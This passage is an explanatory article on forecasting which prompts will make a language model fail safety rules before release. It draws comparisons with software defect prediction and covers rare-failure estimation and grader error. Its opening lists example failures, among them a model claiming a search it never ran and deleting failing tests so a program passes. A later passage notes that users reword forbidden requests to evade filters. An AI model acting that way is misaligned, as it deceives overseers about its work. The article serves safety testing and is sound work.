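# Predicting which inputs will make an AI model misbehave, before it is released

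## What a per-input risk forecast is, and why compare it with software defect prediction

A per-input risk forecast estimates how likely an AI model is to misbehave on a particular input, before anyone has seen the model's response to it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, test a new model before release by sending it prompts and grading the responses. They can try only a tiny share of what users will later send. With forecasts, testers can concentrate on the inputs most likely to make the model misbehave, and an operator can hold back a risky request.

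An input is everything the model receives before it answers: the prompt, any earlier conversation and any instructions from the company running the service. Misbehavior, or failure, is a response that breaks a stated rule. The model might explain how to make a poison, claim to have run a search that it never ran, or "fix" a program by deleting the tests it was failing. A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether a response counts as a failure.

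Language models answer partly at random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) and the software draws one, so the same input can bring a refusal the first time and harmful help the second. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, therefore treat every graded response as the toss of a weighted coin. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if response $j$ to input $i$ is a failure, and 0 otherwise. Then

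$$Y_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the failure probability of input $i$. The number holds only for one model, one choice of sampling settings and one way of grading. A forecaster is a function that takes the input and returns an estimate of $p_i$, or at least a score that tends to rise when $p_i$ does.

Forecasting which inputs will make a model fail is different from spotting harmful prompts. If a model always refuses to discuss poisons, its probability of failing on a request for one is close to zero, however harmful the request, but an innocent-looking prompt can have a high failure probability if it confuses the model. *ForeSight* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its training labels record whether the model's finished response was harmful, regardless of how harmful the prompt was.

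### Which inputs, how likely, how often

Suppose a company sends each of 1,000 test prompts once to an assistant it is about to release and finds 50 failures. It can easily estimate that the model fails about 5% of the time on prompts like these. Identifying which inputs fail is harder, because some of the other 950 would have failed on a second try. Estimating how likely each input is to fail is harder still, because one of the 50 failed prompts may fail nine times in ten while another fails one time in fifty.

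A test can measure a model's overall failure rate accurately and still miss many of the prompts that make it fail. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark built around regulations and company policies, through the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B. The failure rate was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150. But the number of prompts that had failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554, so five responses per prompt missed about half of the prompts that 150 exposed.

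A research programme called Predictable AI starts from the reverse problem, a known average that hides where the failures are. Its founding statement, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog. The performance of two more depends on both conditions together, and the last two fail in no pattern that a simple rule could describe. A passenger heading into foggy mountains learns very little from the average, but could judge whether the first system is likely to do badly by checking a map for winding roads.

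The programme holds that making a system safe on every input is very difficult and sometimes unnecessary, and that a more practical goal is to know in advance where it will work. It uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which a forecaster expects good results from the system. An unreliable system can still be useful inside its envelope. In an experiment the programme cites, a small separate predictor judged which data-formatting tasks four versions of GPT-3 would get wrong. Refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. That experiment concerned plain errors, which are much more common than serious misbehavior, so it shows that the approach can work but gives little evidence of how well it works for safety. Predictability is also worth having only if the model behaves decently, since, as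 the programme concedes, a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

### Before release and at run time

A forecast made before release can inform whether to retrain the model or delay the launch. The developer has days or weeks and can sample the model many times, but has to guess what users will send. A forecast made at run time, while a user waits, informs whether to answer the request, refuse it or pass it to a person. The forecaster can read the actual input, but has to work fast and use little compute.

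Both are "anticipative" in the vocabulary of Predictable AI because they come before the output. A "reactive" predictor, such as a filter that reads the finished answer, has an easier task because it has seen what it is judging. Several recent systems fall between the two. *ForeSight* works from the model's internal state after the first token of the answer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a half-written answer and estimates the average harmfulness of its plausible continuations. In long conversations, the system in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) predicted 88.3% of coming safety failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. It could use the conversation up to that point, so its accuracy does not carry over to a forecaster that must score a fresh prompt, or to a developer who has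 no real conversations yet.

### What software defect prediction does

Software engineers have worked on a similar problem for much longer. A large program has thousands of files, and some contain undiscovered bugs. Testing and code inspection are expensive, and bugs cluster in a minority of files, so it makes sense to focus on the files most likely to have them, as Menzies explains in *Retrospective* (2025), a look back at one of the field's most cited papers. Defect prediction is the attempt to identify those files from measurements of the code and its history. *Assessing the Early Bird Heuristic (for Predicting Project Quality)* (Shrikanth and Menzies, 2021) traces it to a 1971 study by Akiyama, who predicted defects in a Fujitsu system from the size of its code.

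The measurements come in two kinds. Product measures describe the code as it stands, such as its length or its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through it. Process measures describe the code's history, including how often and how recently programmers changed it and how many bugs they had already found in it. Graves, Karr and colleagues (1998), in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, compared the two on a 1.5-million-line part of a telephone switching system. They used only what was on record at the end of March 1994 to predict faults in 80 modules (groups of files) over the next two years. The number of past changes predicted faults clearly better than length did, and length added nothing once changes were taken into account. Their best model summed a contribution from every change to a module, with large changes counting for more and each contribution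 shrinking by about half per year. They also found it hard to beat a very crude rule, which predicts that a module's future faults will be proportional to its past ones.

A few years later Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell, in *Using Static Analysis to Determine Where to Focus Dynamic Testing Effort*, turned this into a routine for testers at AT&T. They followed an inventory system through twelve releases, and before each release from the third on, they ranked every file by how many faults they expected in it. The top 20% of files held between 71% and 85% of the faults.

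Training or checking a predictor requires knowing which files had bugs, and companies seldom keep a clean record of that. The AT&T change forms did not say whether a change was a bug fix, so Ostrand and colleagues counted a change as a fix if it touched only one or two files, a rule the testers suggested and a small sample supported. Most later researchers have used an algorithm called SZZ. It searches the descriptions of code changes for bug report numbers, marks the matching changes as fixes, and then traces each repaired line back to the earlier change that last modified it, which it labels as the source of the bug. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) checked the results by hand in 38 open-source projects. Only about half of the changes that SZZ marked as bug fixes were bug fixes, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. Wrong labels did little harm in the training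 data, but in the test data they could significantly change a predictor's measured performance. The same problem could affect any AI forecaster whose failures are labeled by an automated grader.

The field grew quickly after 2000. NASA data sets from 2003 and a public repository called PROMISE let researchers work on the same data, and Hall, Beecham and colleagues, in *A Systematic Literature Review on Fault Prediction Performance in Software Engineering*, counted 208 studies published between 2000 and 2010. Some studies predicted whether each piece of code was faulty, while others predicted the number of faults or a ranking. Researchers then turned towards "just-in-time" prediction. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Prime Video, defines this as estimating, when a programmer submits a code change, whether the change will introduce a defect.

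Large companies now rely on such scores. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a model at Meta that scores each code change by how likely it is to cause a serious incident. The model uses the size of the change, the author's experience and the past record of the files. Meta blocks the riskiest changes during holidays and other sensitive periods. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the score also helped decide which changes could skip human review. Changes that went through this automated route caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of the rest. Most of that gap may reflect selection, since only changes that already looked safe were eligible.

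### How far the comparison goes

| Defect prediction | Forecasting misbehavior |
|---|---|
| File, module or code change | Input |
| Project | Domain of inputs, such as medical questions or coding tasks |
| Software release | Model version |
| Code size, complexity, change history | Wording of the prompt, the model's internal activations, failures on similar prompts |
| Bug report traced back to a file | Grader's verdict on a response |
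| Inspection and testing time | Extra sampling and human review |

The two fields also share practical questions. Engineers have long asked whether a defect predictor trained on one project works on another. The AI equivalent is whether a forecaster trained on coding tasks works on medical ones. Shrikanth and Menzies point out that a predictor retrained for each release may classify the same change as defective in one release and clean in the next.

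Software defect prediction is also a useful comparison because research on AI forecasters is young enough to avoid some of its mistakes. Of the 208 studies that Hall and colleagues collected, only 36 gave enough information about their data and methods for a proper comparison. Another 41 failed the first check because they either reported correlations without predicting anything or tested the predictor on its training data. Menzies complains that researchers reused the same few data sets for so long that the journal he edits now rejects papers based on some that he collected in 2005.

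The most fundamental limit of the comparison is that software defect prediction looks for faults, while a per-input risk forecast predicts failures. Hall and colleagues define a fault as something static in the code, and a failure as its possible result. A fault is there whether or not anyone runs the code, and an engineer can eventually find the line that contains it. An AI forecaster has no such line to find, and the failure it predicts depends partly on chance. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) makes a related contrast between conventional code and prompts, which are ambiguous text running on a "non-deterministic, probabilistic engine".

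Chance puts a ceiling on accuracy. One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), where lower is better. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* works it out for an event with a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster that says exactly 0.7 every time has an average score of

$$0.7 \times (0.7-1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7-0)^2 = 0.21,$$

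and nobody can do better without knowing how the coin will land.

Inputs are also unlimited in number. Ostrand and colleagues could rank all 1,740 files in the last AT&T release, so "the top 20%" was a definite set of files. The riskiest 10% of inputs is always the riskiest 10% of some sample, and a different sample would give a different figure.

Another difference is that users choose the inputs. Programmers rarely write a file to slip a bug past a predictor, but some users reword a forbidden request until the model complies. Once an operator blocks the highest-scoring prompts, those users have a reason to look for prompts that score low.

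Finally, a new prompt has no change history, which was the best evidence Graves and colleagues had. The nearest substitute is the model's record on similar prompts, but that is indirect evidence and goes out of date when the developer retrains the model.

### Counting hits and misses

Both fields use the same basic measures of accuracy, and a table of counts is enough to define most of them. In the earlier example, 50 of the company's 1,000 prompts led to failures. Suppose a forecaster flagged the 100 prompts with the highest scores.

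| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all inputs that failed, 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that failed, 30 of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of failing inputs that the forecaster flagged, 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it flagged, 70 of 950, or about 7.4%. Precision drops as failures become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

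Lift compares the failure rate among the highest-scored inputs with the failure rate among all of them. Here it is 30% divided by 5%, or 6. Dividing recall by the share of inputs flagged gives the same answer (60% over 10%), so results from the two fields are easy to compare. Adams and colleagues illustrate Meta's risk score with the table's proportions, 10% of changes flagged and 60% of the incident-causing ones caught. In the earlier measurements by Abreu and colleagues, flagging 10% with a simple statistical model caught 27.9%, a lift of about 2.8. Broadwater and Broadwater got a lift of 2.54 for Qwen and 1.87 for a second small model, Gemma 3n E4B. Their test was harder in one respect, because they ranked only prompts that had already passed five tries, which removed the most obvious failures.

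All of these figures depend on the forecaster's threshold for flagging an input, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing input has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains $50 \times 950 = 47{,}500$ such pairs. If "flagged" and "not flagged" were the only two scores, the failing input would have the higher score in 26,400 pairs and tie in 19,700, for an AUROC of about 0.76.

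Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed failure rates. A forecaster that assigned a 30% chance of failure to each flagged prompt and 2.2% to every other prompt would be well calibrated, since 30 of the 100 flagged prompts and 20 of the 900 unflagged ones failed. If it assigned 90% and 50% instead, it would flag the same prompts and have the same precision, recall, lift and AUROC, but its probabilities would imply 540 failures instead of the actual 50. A forecaster that assigned 5% to every prompt would predict the correct total but would not help identify which prompts fail.

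## Measuring how risky an input really is

Developers train and test a forecaster on inputs whose risk they have already measured. Errors in those measurements limit how accurate the forecaster can be and how well anyone can judge its accuracy. Most of these errors occur because the testers sampled too few responses to see a rare failure or because the grader mislabeled responses.

### What a clean record proves

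Suppose a model has failure probability $p$ on some input, and a tester samples $N$ independent responses. Each response is clean with probability $1-p$, so the chance of seeing no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

If the model fails once in a thousand tries on average ($p = 0.001$), five samples will contain no failures 99.5% of the time, and 150 samples will contain none 86% of the time. A tester would need 2,995 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

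The same formula gives the risk that a clean record leaves open. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well once $N$ reaches a few dozen.

| Clean responses | Chance of this record if $p = 0.001$ | 95% upper bound on $p$ |
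|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 45% |
| 150 | 86% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

A prompt with five clean answers could therefore still fail almost half the time.

The AIRBench runs of Broadwater and Broadwater show how little even a long run without failures can prove. They drew 150 responses per prompt, separately from an initial five. Of the 771 prompts that had made Qwen fail in the first five responses, seven produced no failure in the later 150. For Gemma, it was eight of 84. Either those prompts fail so rarely that the first run caught a failure by luck, or the grader mislabeled a response in that run.

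Developers often report zero failures across a whole test rather than on a single prompt. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the formula, the true average rate could still be as high as 0.11%, or about one run in 900. This bound applies only to the average across prompts. If each run had used a different prompt, the model could fail half the time on one of them, and the test would still have an even chance of missing it.

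### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures short tests miss. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, to five openly available models, without trying to trick them into ignoring their training. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. They collected one answer per request, and then 10,000 more.

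| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts requests that produced a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 tries, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, not of attempts. On many of the requests, it complied only a handful of times. The two columns also differ in how the answers were generated. The single answer was "greedy", meaning the model always took its most probable next token, while the 10,000 answers were sampled at random according to the model's own probabilities (a temperature of 1). Some of the increase between the columns may come from this difference.

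With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B because it gave harmful answers to fewer requests, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. Rare failures still matter for a popular service, because a model that fails once in a million queries will fail about once a day if it answers a million queries a day.

The exercise took more than three million responses per model, so few developers could repeat it for every prompt in a large test set. Even then, the estimates of the smallest probabilities were imprecise. For example, ten failures in 10,000 tries give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.048% to 0.18%.

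### Sampling from a less safe model

Researchers have found ways to estimate how often rare failures happen using fewer samples. The leading methods use a less safe variant of the model that fails much more often on the same input.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old statistical technique. The tester samples from the variant, where failures are common, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model under test gives response $x$ to the input, let $v(x)$ be the same probability for the variant, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the grader calls $x$ a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the total probability of all failing responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by $v(x)$ changes nothing:

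$$p = \sum_x m(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x v(x)\,\frac{m(x)}{v(x)}\,h(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the variant. The tester can therefore draw $k$ responses $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the variant and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{m(x)}{v(x)}.$$

The weight $w$ is below 1 for a response that the variant is more likely to give than the model is, so each such failure counts as less than one failure. To find the weight, the tester divides the model's probability for each token in the response by the variant's, then multiplies these ratios. This requires access to both models' token probabilities. The estimate is correct on average as long as the variant has some chance of producing every failing response that the model can produce.

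How far a single estimate strays from that average depends on the weights. The variance of the estimate is the mean of $w^2h$ under the variant, minus $p^2$, all divided by $k$. Since $v(x)\,w(x)^2 = m(x)\,w(x)$, this becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p\,(\bar w - p)}{k},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight of the responses that the model under test gives when it fails. In direct sampling every weight is 1 and the variance is $p(1-p)/k$. When failures are rare, importance sampling therefore cuts the number of samples by a factor of roughly $1/\bar w$. The ideal variant would give only failing responses, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight would then equal $p$ and the variance would be zero, but building that variant would require knowing $p$ already.

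Suppose a model fails on a request once in 1,000 tries, and that every failing response is 200 times as likely under the variant. The variant then fails 20% of the time, and each of its failures has a weight of 0.005. A batch of 500 responses from the variant should contain about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of $100 \times 0.005 / 500 = 0.001$ with a typical error of 9%. Direct sampling would need about 125,000 responses for the same precision.

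Real variants work less well. Suppose the variant produces half of the model's failures only a tenth as often as the model does, so each of those failures has a weight of 10. A batch of 500 will usually contain none of them, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In about one batch in 40, a single such failure will appear and raise the estimate to 20 times the true rate. The average over many batches is still exactly right, but no single batch gives a good estimate.

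A variant that departs further from the original fails more often, but its weights are more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the requests to choose among variants and applied the chosen one to the rest. Their estimates matched the 10,000-sample counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 questions for each behavior. The advantage over direct sampling was largest where the behavior was rarest.

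The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. The comparison left out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries, and a request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer would produce only one on average in that many tries. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a request, and rewording the request could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

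Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on far rarer events. To check the estimates, they chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. They covered more than 300 events in two small models, some with a probability of one in a billion. In the setting where estimates were easiest to verify, importance sampling used on average less than 1/800 of the computing power of direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. With 128 samples per estimate, the error was typically within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but the events were much simpler than a harmful conversation.

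Importance sampling fails if the tester cannot produce an example of the failure. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random. ARC therefore also tried extrapolating from the internal activations of small models, which doesn't require an example of the rare output. In its experiments, which varied the input and kept the model's choice of token fixed for each input, this method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling.

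### Extrapolating from where failures are common

Logit Path Extrapolation also avoids waiting for the rare failure, but it compares failure rates where importance sampling reweights individual responses. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, start from the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before the software turns them into probabilities. At every step of a response they blend the logits of the model under test with those of a less safe variant:

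$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{model}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{variant}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the blend is the model itself, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the variant. Blends in between behave like a series of models of increasing safety. The software draws a token from the blend, adds it to the text, and recomputes both sets of logits for the next token.

The procedure starts at $\alpha = 0.95$ and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, with ten responses at each step, until at least half of them are failures. It then moves back towards the model, this time with between 13 and 100 responses per step, and stops when a step produces no failures. Finally it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate,

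$$\log_{10} P(\alpha) \approx a + b\,\alpha,$$

and reads off the value at $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose 100 responses at each of three steps give failure rates of 40%, 13% and 4% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.6 and 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 per step, so the line reaches 0.13% at $\alpha = 1$, or about one failure in 800 responses. This estimate requires only 300 responses, plus those used in the search, but it is sensitive to chance. With two failures instead of four at $\alpha = 0.7$, the line would have reached 0.025%, a fifth as much.

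The straight line is an empirical pattern that Pernice and Aranguri observed at failure rates below 50%, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings. If the curve bends between the last measured point and $\alpha = 1$, the estimate will be wrong, and more samples at the measured points will not fix it.

Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B with requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts. They kept only the requests that the model never complied with in 100 tries, then divided these into requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 tries and requests it never complied with. The method distinguished the two groups as well as direct sampling did, measured by AUROC, with up to 30 times fewer responses. AUROC measures only how well the method ranks prompts, so this result doesn't show how close each estimated probability was to the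 truth. The method also beat importance sampling, but for that comparison Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from their variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, on 41 failure rates of versions of Qwen3-8B. The failures were security flaws in short pieces of code, which a program could detect. Their own extrapolation method, a successor to Logit Path Extrapolation, used batches of 1,024 graded responses and came within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 rates. Importance sampling was more accurate when the less safe model also wrote nearly all the faulty programs that the model under test wrote. When it rarely wrote them, importance sampling could be very inaccurate. For one failure rate of about 0.012%, both importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low, while extrapolation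 was 31% too high. Extrapolation also made large errors, five times too high in one case and eight times too low in another.

A tester cannot know in advance which situation applies, because finding out requires the direct count that both methods are meant to avoid. Reichherzer and colleagues compute both estimates from the same batch and use one to check the other. A large gap between the two is a good reason to sample that input directly.

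### When the grader is wrong

All of these methods rely on the grader. Broadwater and Broadwater graded their AIRBench responses with GPT-4o-mini, and one of them then graded 200 of the responses without seeing the model's grades.

| | Human: failure | Human: not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: failure | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Grader: not a failure | 23 | 87 | 110 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

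The human and the automated grader agreed on 160 responses, or 80.0%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two graders who assigned verdicts at random, with the same totals as these two, would agree 50.2% of the time, so kappa is $(0.800 - 0.502)/(1 - 0.502) = 0.598$. The automated grader flagged 76.0% of the responses that the human marked as failures, and the human agreed with 81.1% of its failure verdicts.

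The grader used the label "harmful" for outright harmful content and the vaguer label "non-refusal" for failing to disengage properly from a harmful task. The human agreed that all 12 "harmful" responses were failures. All 17 false alarms came from the 77 "non-refusal" responses. The human labels also varied. In an earlier check, before the annotator had trained on the AIRBench rules, agreement was 74.1% and kappa was 0.484.

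The 200 responses contained far more flagged answers than a random sample would, so the grader's error rates on them don't apply to the whole experiment. The grader wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 acceptable responses, or 16%. If it wrongly flagged acceptable responses at that rate throughout the experiment, it would have recorded failures in at least 16% of all responses, but it recorded 7.5% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma.

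A grader's false positive rate matters a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of responses, and its grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. Out of 100,000 responses, the grader catches 90 of the 100 failures but also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable responses. The tester records 1,089 failures, about eleven times the true number, and 92% of them are false. A forecaster trained on those labels would mostly learn which prompts lead the grader to flag acceptable responses.

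In general, with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, a true failure rate $p$ produces a recorded rate of

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = Rp + F(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978 that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for automated graders. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates:

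$$\hat p = \frac{p_{\text{recorded}} - F}{R - F}.$$

In the example this is $(0.01089 - 0.01)/(0.90 - 0.01) = 0.001$, the true rate. But the tester has to estimate $R$ and $F$ from responses that people have labeled, and small errors in those estimates can ruin the result. If the tester believed the grader's false-positive rate was 1% and it was really 0.9%, the corrected failure rate would be negative. If it were really 1.1%, the corrected rate would be about twice the true one. Estimating $F$ to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 human-labeled acceptable responses.

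Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of its grader's error rates on a set of film data from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction is unstable whenever $R - F$ is small, as it is for a grader that is barely better than guessing.

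Missed failures weaken the zero-failure bound as well. If the grader catches only a fraction $R$ of failures (its recall), $N$ clean verdicts give an upper bound on the failure rate of about $3/(RN)$ instead of $3/N$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader for transaction agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for customers) whose recall was only about 0.2 on the types of failure studied. At that recall, 1,000 clean verdicts would give an upper bound of about 1.5%. If nobody has measured the recall, clean verdicts give no bound.

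More samples do not reduce grader error, and they can make its effect worse when the question is whether a prompt *ever* fails. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a prompt that never fails has a 78% chance of at least one recorded failure in 150 responses. The experiment by Angell and colleagues is even more vulnerable, because a grader that wrongly flags one acceptable response in 10,000 would record a failure on 63% of requests that never fail. They name fallible graders as a limitation but report no human check of these verdicts. The same grader recorded failures on only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if its mistakes were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about one response in 50,000. Grader error is therefore unlikely to explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, unless Llama's refusals were harder to grade.

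Importance sampling does not correct the grader's mistakes. In the earlier example, the variant failed 20% of the time and each real failure had a weight of 0.005. An ordinary refusal is slightly less likely under the variant than under the model, so its weight is about 1.25. One refusal wrongly flagged as a failure therefore counts as much as 250 real failures. With the same imperfect grader, the estimate would converge to 1.089% instead of 0.1%, no matter how many samples the tester drew.

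The most practical remedy is for people to check every failure the grader records. In the example of 100,000 responses, they would read 1,089 and confirm 90 as real failures, which gives an estimate of 0.09%. They would still miss the ten failures among the almost 99,000 responses that the grader passed. A random sample of those responses would rarely include a failure, so a better way to estimate the grader's recall is to test it on failures that people have already identified.

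### Wrong labels in defect prediction

Software researchers took years to discover how inaccurate their labels were. They had treated every report categorized as a "bug" in a project's database as evidence of a fault in the code. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) reclassified 7,401 reports from five open-source Java projects according to the work that the programmers had done. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as a request for a new feature or a correction to the documentation. As a result, 39% of the files marked as defective in the data had never had a bug.

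The errors also distorted the ranking of files, which is what a tester would use. Between 16% and 40% of the files in the top tenth for bugs did not belong there. A predictor trained on such data partly predicts where programmers will add features. Much of the confusion arose because people meant different things by "bug", a problem similar to the one with the "non-refusal" label in AIRBench. The true error may be larger, because a second researcher rechecked only the reports that the first had called misclassified.

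Tracing bugs back to code adds errors. The SZZ algorithm relies on matching bug report numbers to the descriptions of code changes. Herbold and colleagues describe a developer on the Apache Nutch project who created a test report numbered 1. SZZ could then mistake any later change by that developer for a bug fix if its description contained the number 1. Many data sets also assign a bug to a release if someone reports it within six months of the release. With that rule, the labels missed two defective files for every one they correctly identified.

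Labeling errors can make a predictor look better than it is, as well as worse. Herbold and colleagues imagine 100 files, 25 of them defective, and a labeling method that marks 50 as defective. A useless predictor that flags every file would have a measured precision of 50%, twice its real precision of 25%.

The closest parallel to a prompt with a short clean record is a dormant defect, a bug that goes undiscovered for several releases after a programmer introduces it, leaving the code labeled as clean until then. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) gives an example from Apache BookKeeper. Someone labeling the data at the time would have marked one file as clean in releases seven and eight, but after release eleven would have marked it as defective in both.

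Falessi and colleagues trained 15 kinds of predictor on data from 19 Apache projects, once with the labels available at the time and once with labels that took later discoveries into account. Dormant defects clearly lowered the recall of all 15 but had no significant effect on precision. This seems to conflict with the finding by Herbold and colleagues that wrong training labels did little harm. A likely explanation is that dormant defects make defective files look clean, never the reverse, so a predictor learns to flag too little. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020), an earlier paper on the same data, found that tests using labels that miss dormant defects would probably fail to identify the best predictor.

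The successful remedy was to drop the files labeled clean in the most recent release and keep the ones labeled defective, which raised recall by about 30%. Going back much further made the predictors worse, because they had less data to learn from and it was older.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. With Qwen, 4,923 of the AIRBench prompts produced no failures in their first five responses, but 790 of those (16%) failed in the longer run. A developer who labels all 4,923 as safe trains the forecaster on dormant failures labeled as safe. A better approach is to store the number of failures and tries for each prompt, so that zero out of five carries less weight than zero out of 5,000. AI developers also have the advantage that they can sample more responses at any time, while a software team has to wait for someone to encounter the bug. But they can do this only while they can still run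 exactly the same model. Broadwater and Broadwater used a commercial hosting service and kept no record of the exact model revisions behind their results.

AI developers would do harm if they copied the habit, from defect prediction, of removing records with conflicting labels. In *An empirical study of public data quality problems in cross project defect prediction*, Sun, Li and Sun (2018) found that 28 of 65 widely used data sets contained pieces of code with identical measurements but opposite labels, and removed those records as inconsistent. With a language model, opposite labels for the same prompt are normal. A prompt that fails twice in ten tries will have eight records labeled "safe" and two labeled "failure", and together they give the best available estimate of its failure probability.

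Careful labeling is slow. Herzig and colleagues took about four minutes per report, 725 hours in all. At that speed, one person could check the 1,089 recorded failures in the earlier example in about nine working days. If there isn't time to check everything, the results of Herbold and colleagues suggest starting with the test data.

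## Building a predictor from the prompt or the model's activations

Once testers have graded responses to a few thousand prompts, they can train a forecaster to score untried prompts. They describe each prompt by a list of numbers, called features, use the recorded failures as labels, and fit a function that turns features into a risk score. The main choice is where the features come from. A text-based forecaster uses only the prompt's wording, so anyone who can query the model can build one. A probe uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the prompt, so building one requires access to the model's internals.

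### Scoring a prompt by its text

Broadwater and Broadwater built a text-based forecaster to rank prompts that had not yet produced a failure, so that testers could sample more responses to the ones most likely to fail. They had five graded responses to each of the 5,694 AIRBench prompts, and most prompts had produced no failures.

Each prompt had 1,059 features. Of these, 1,024 came from an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The other 35 were simple measurements of the wording, such as length, punctuation, reading difficulty, misspellings, negations and references to authority.

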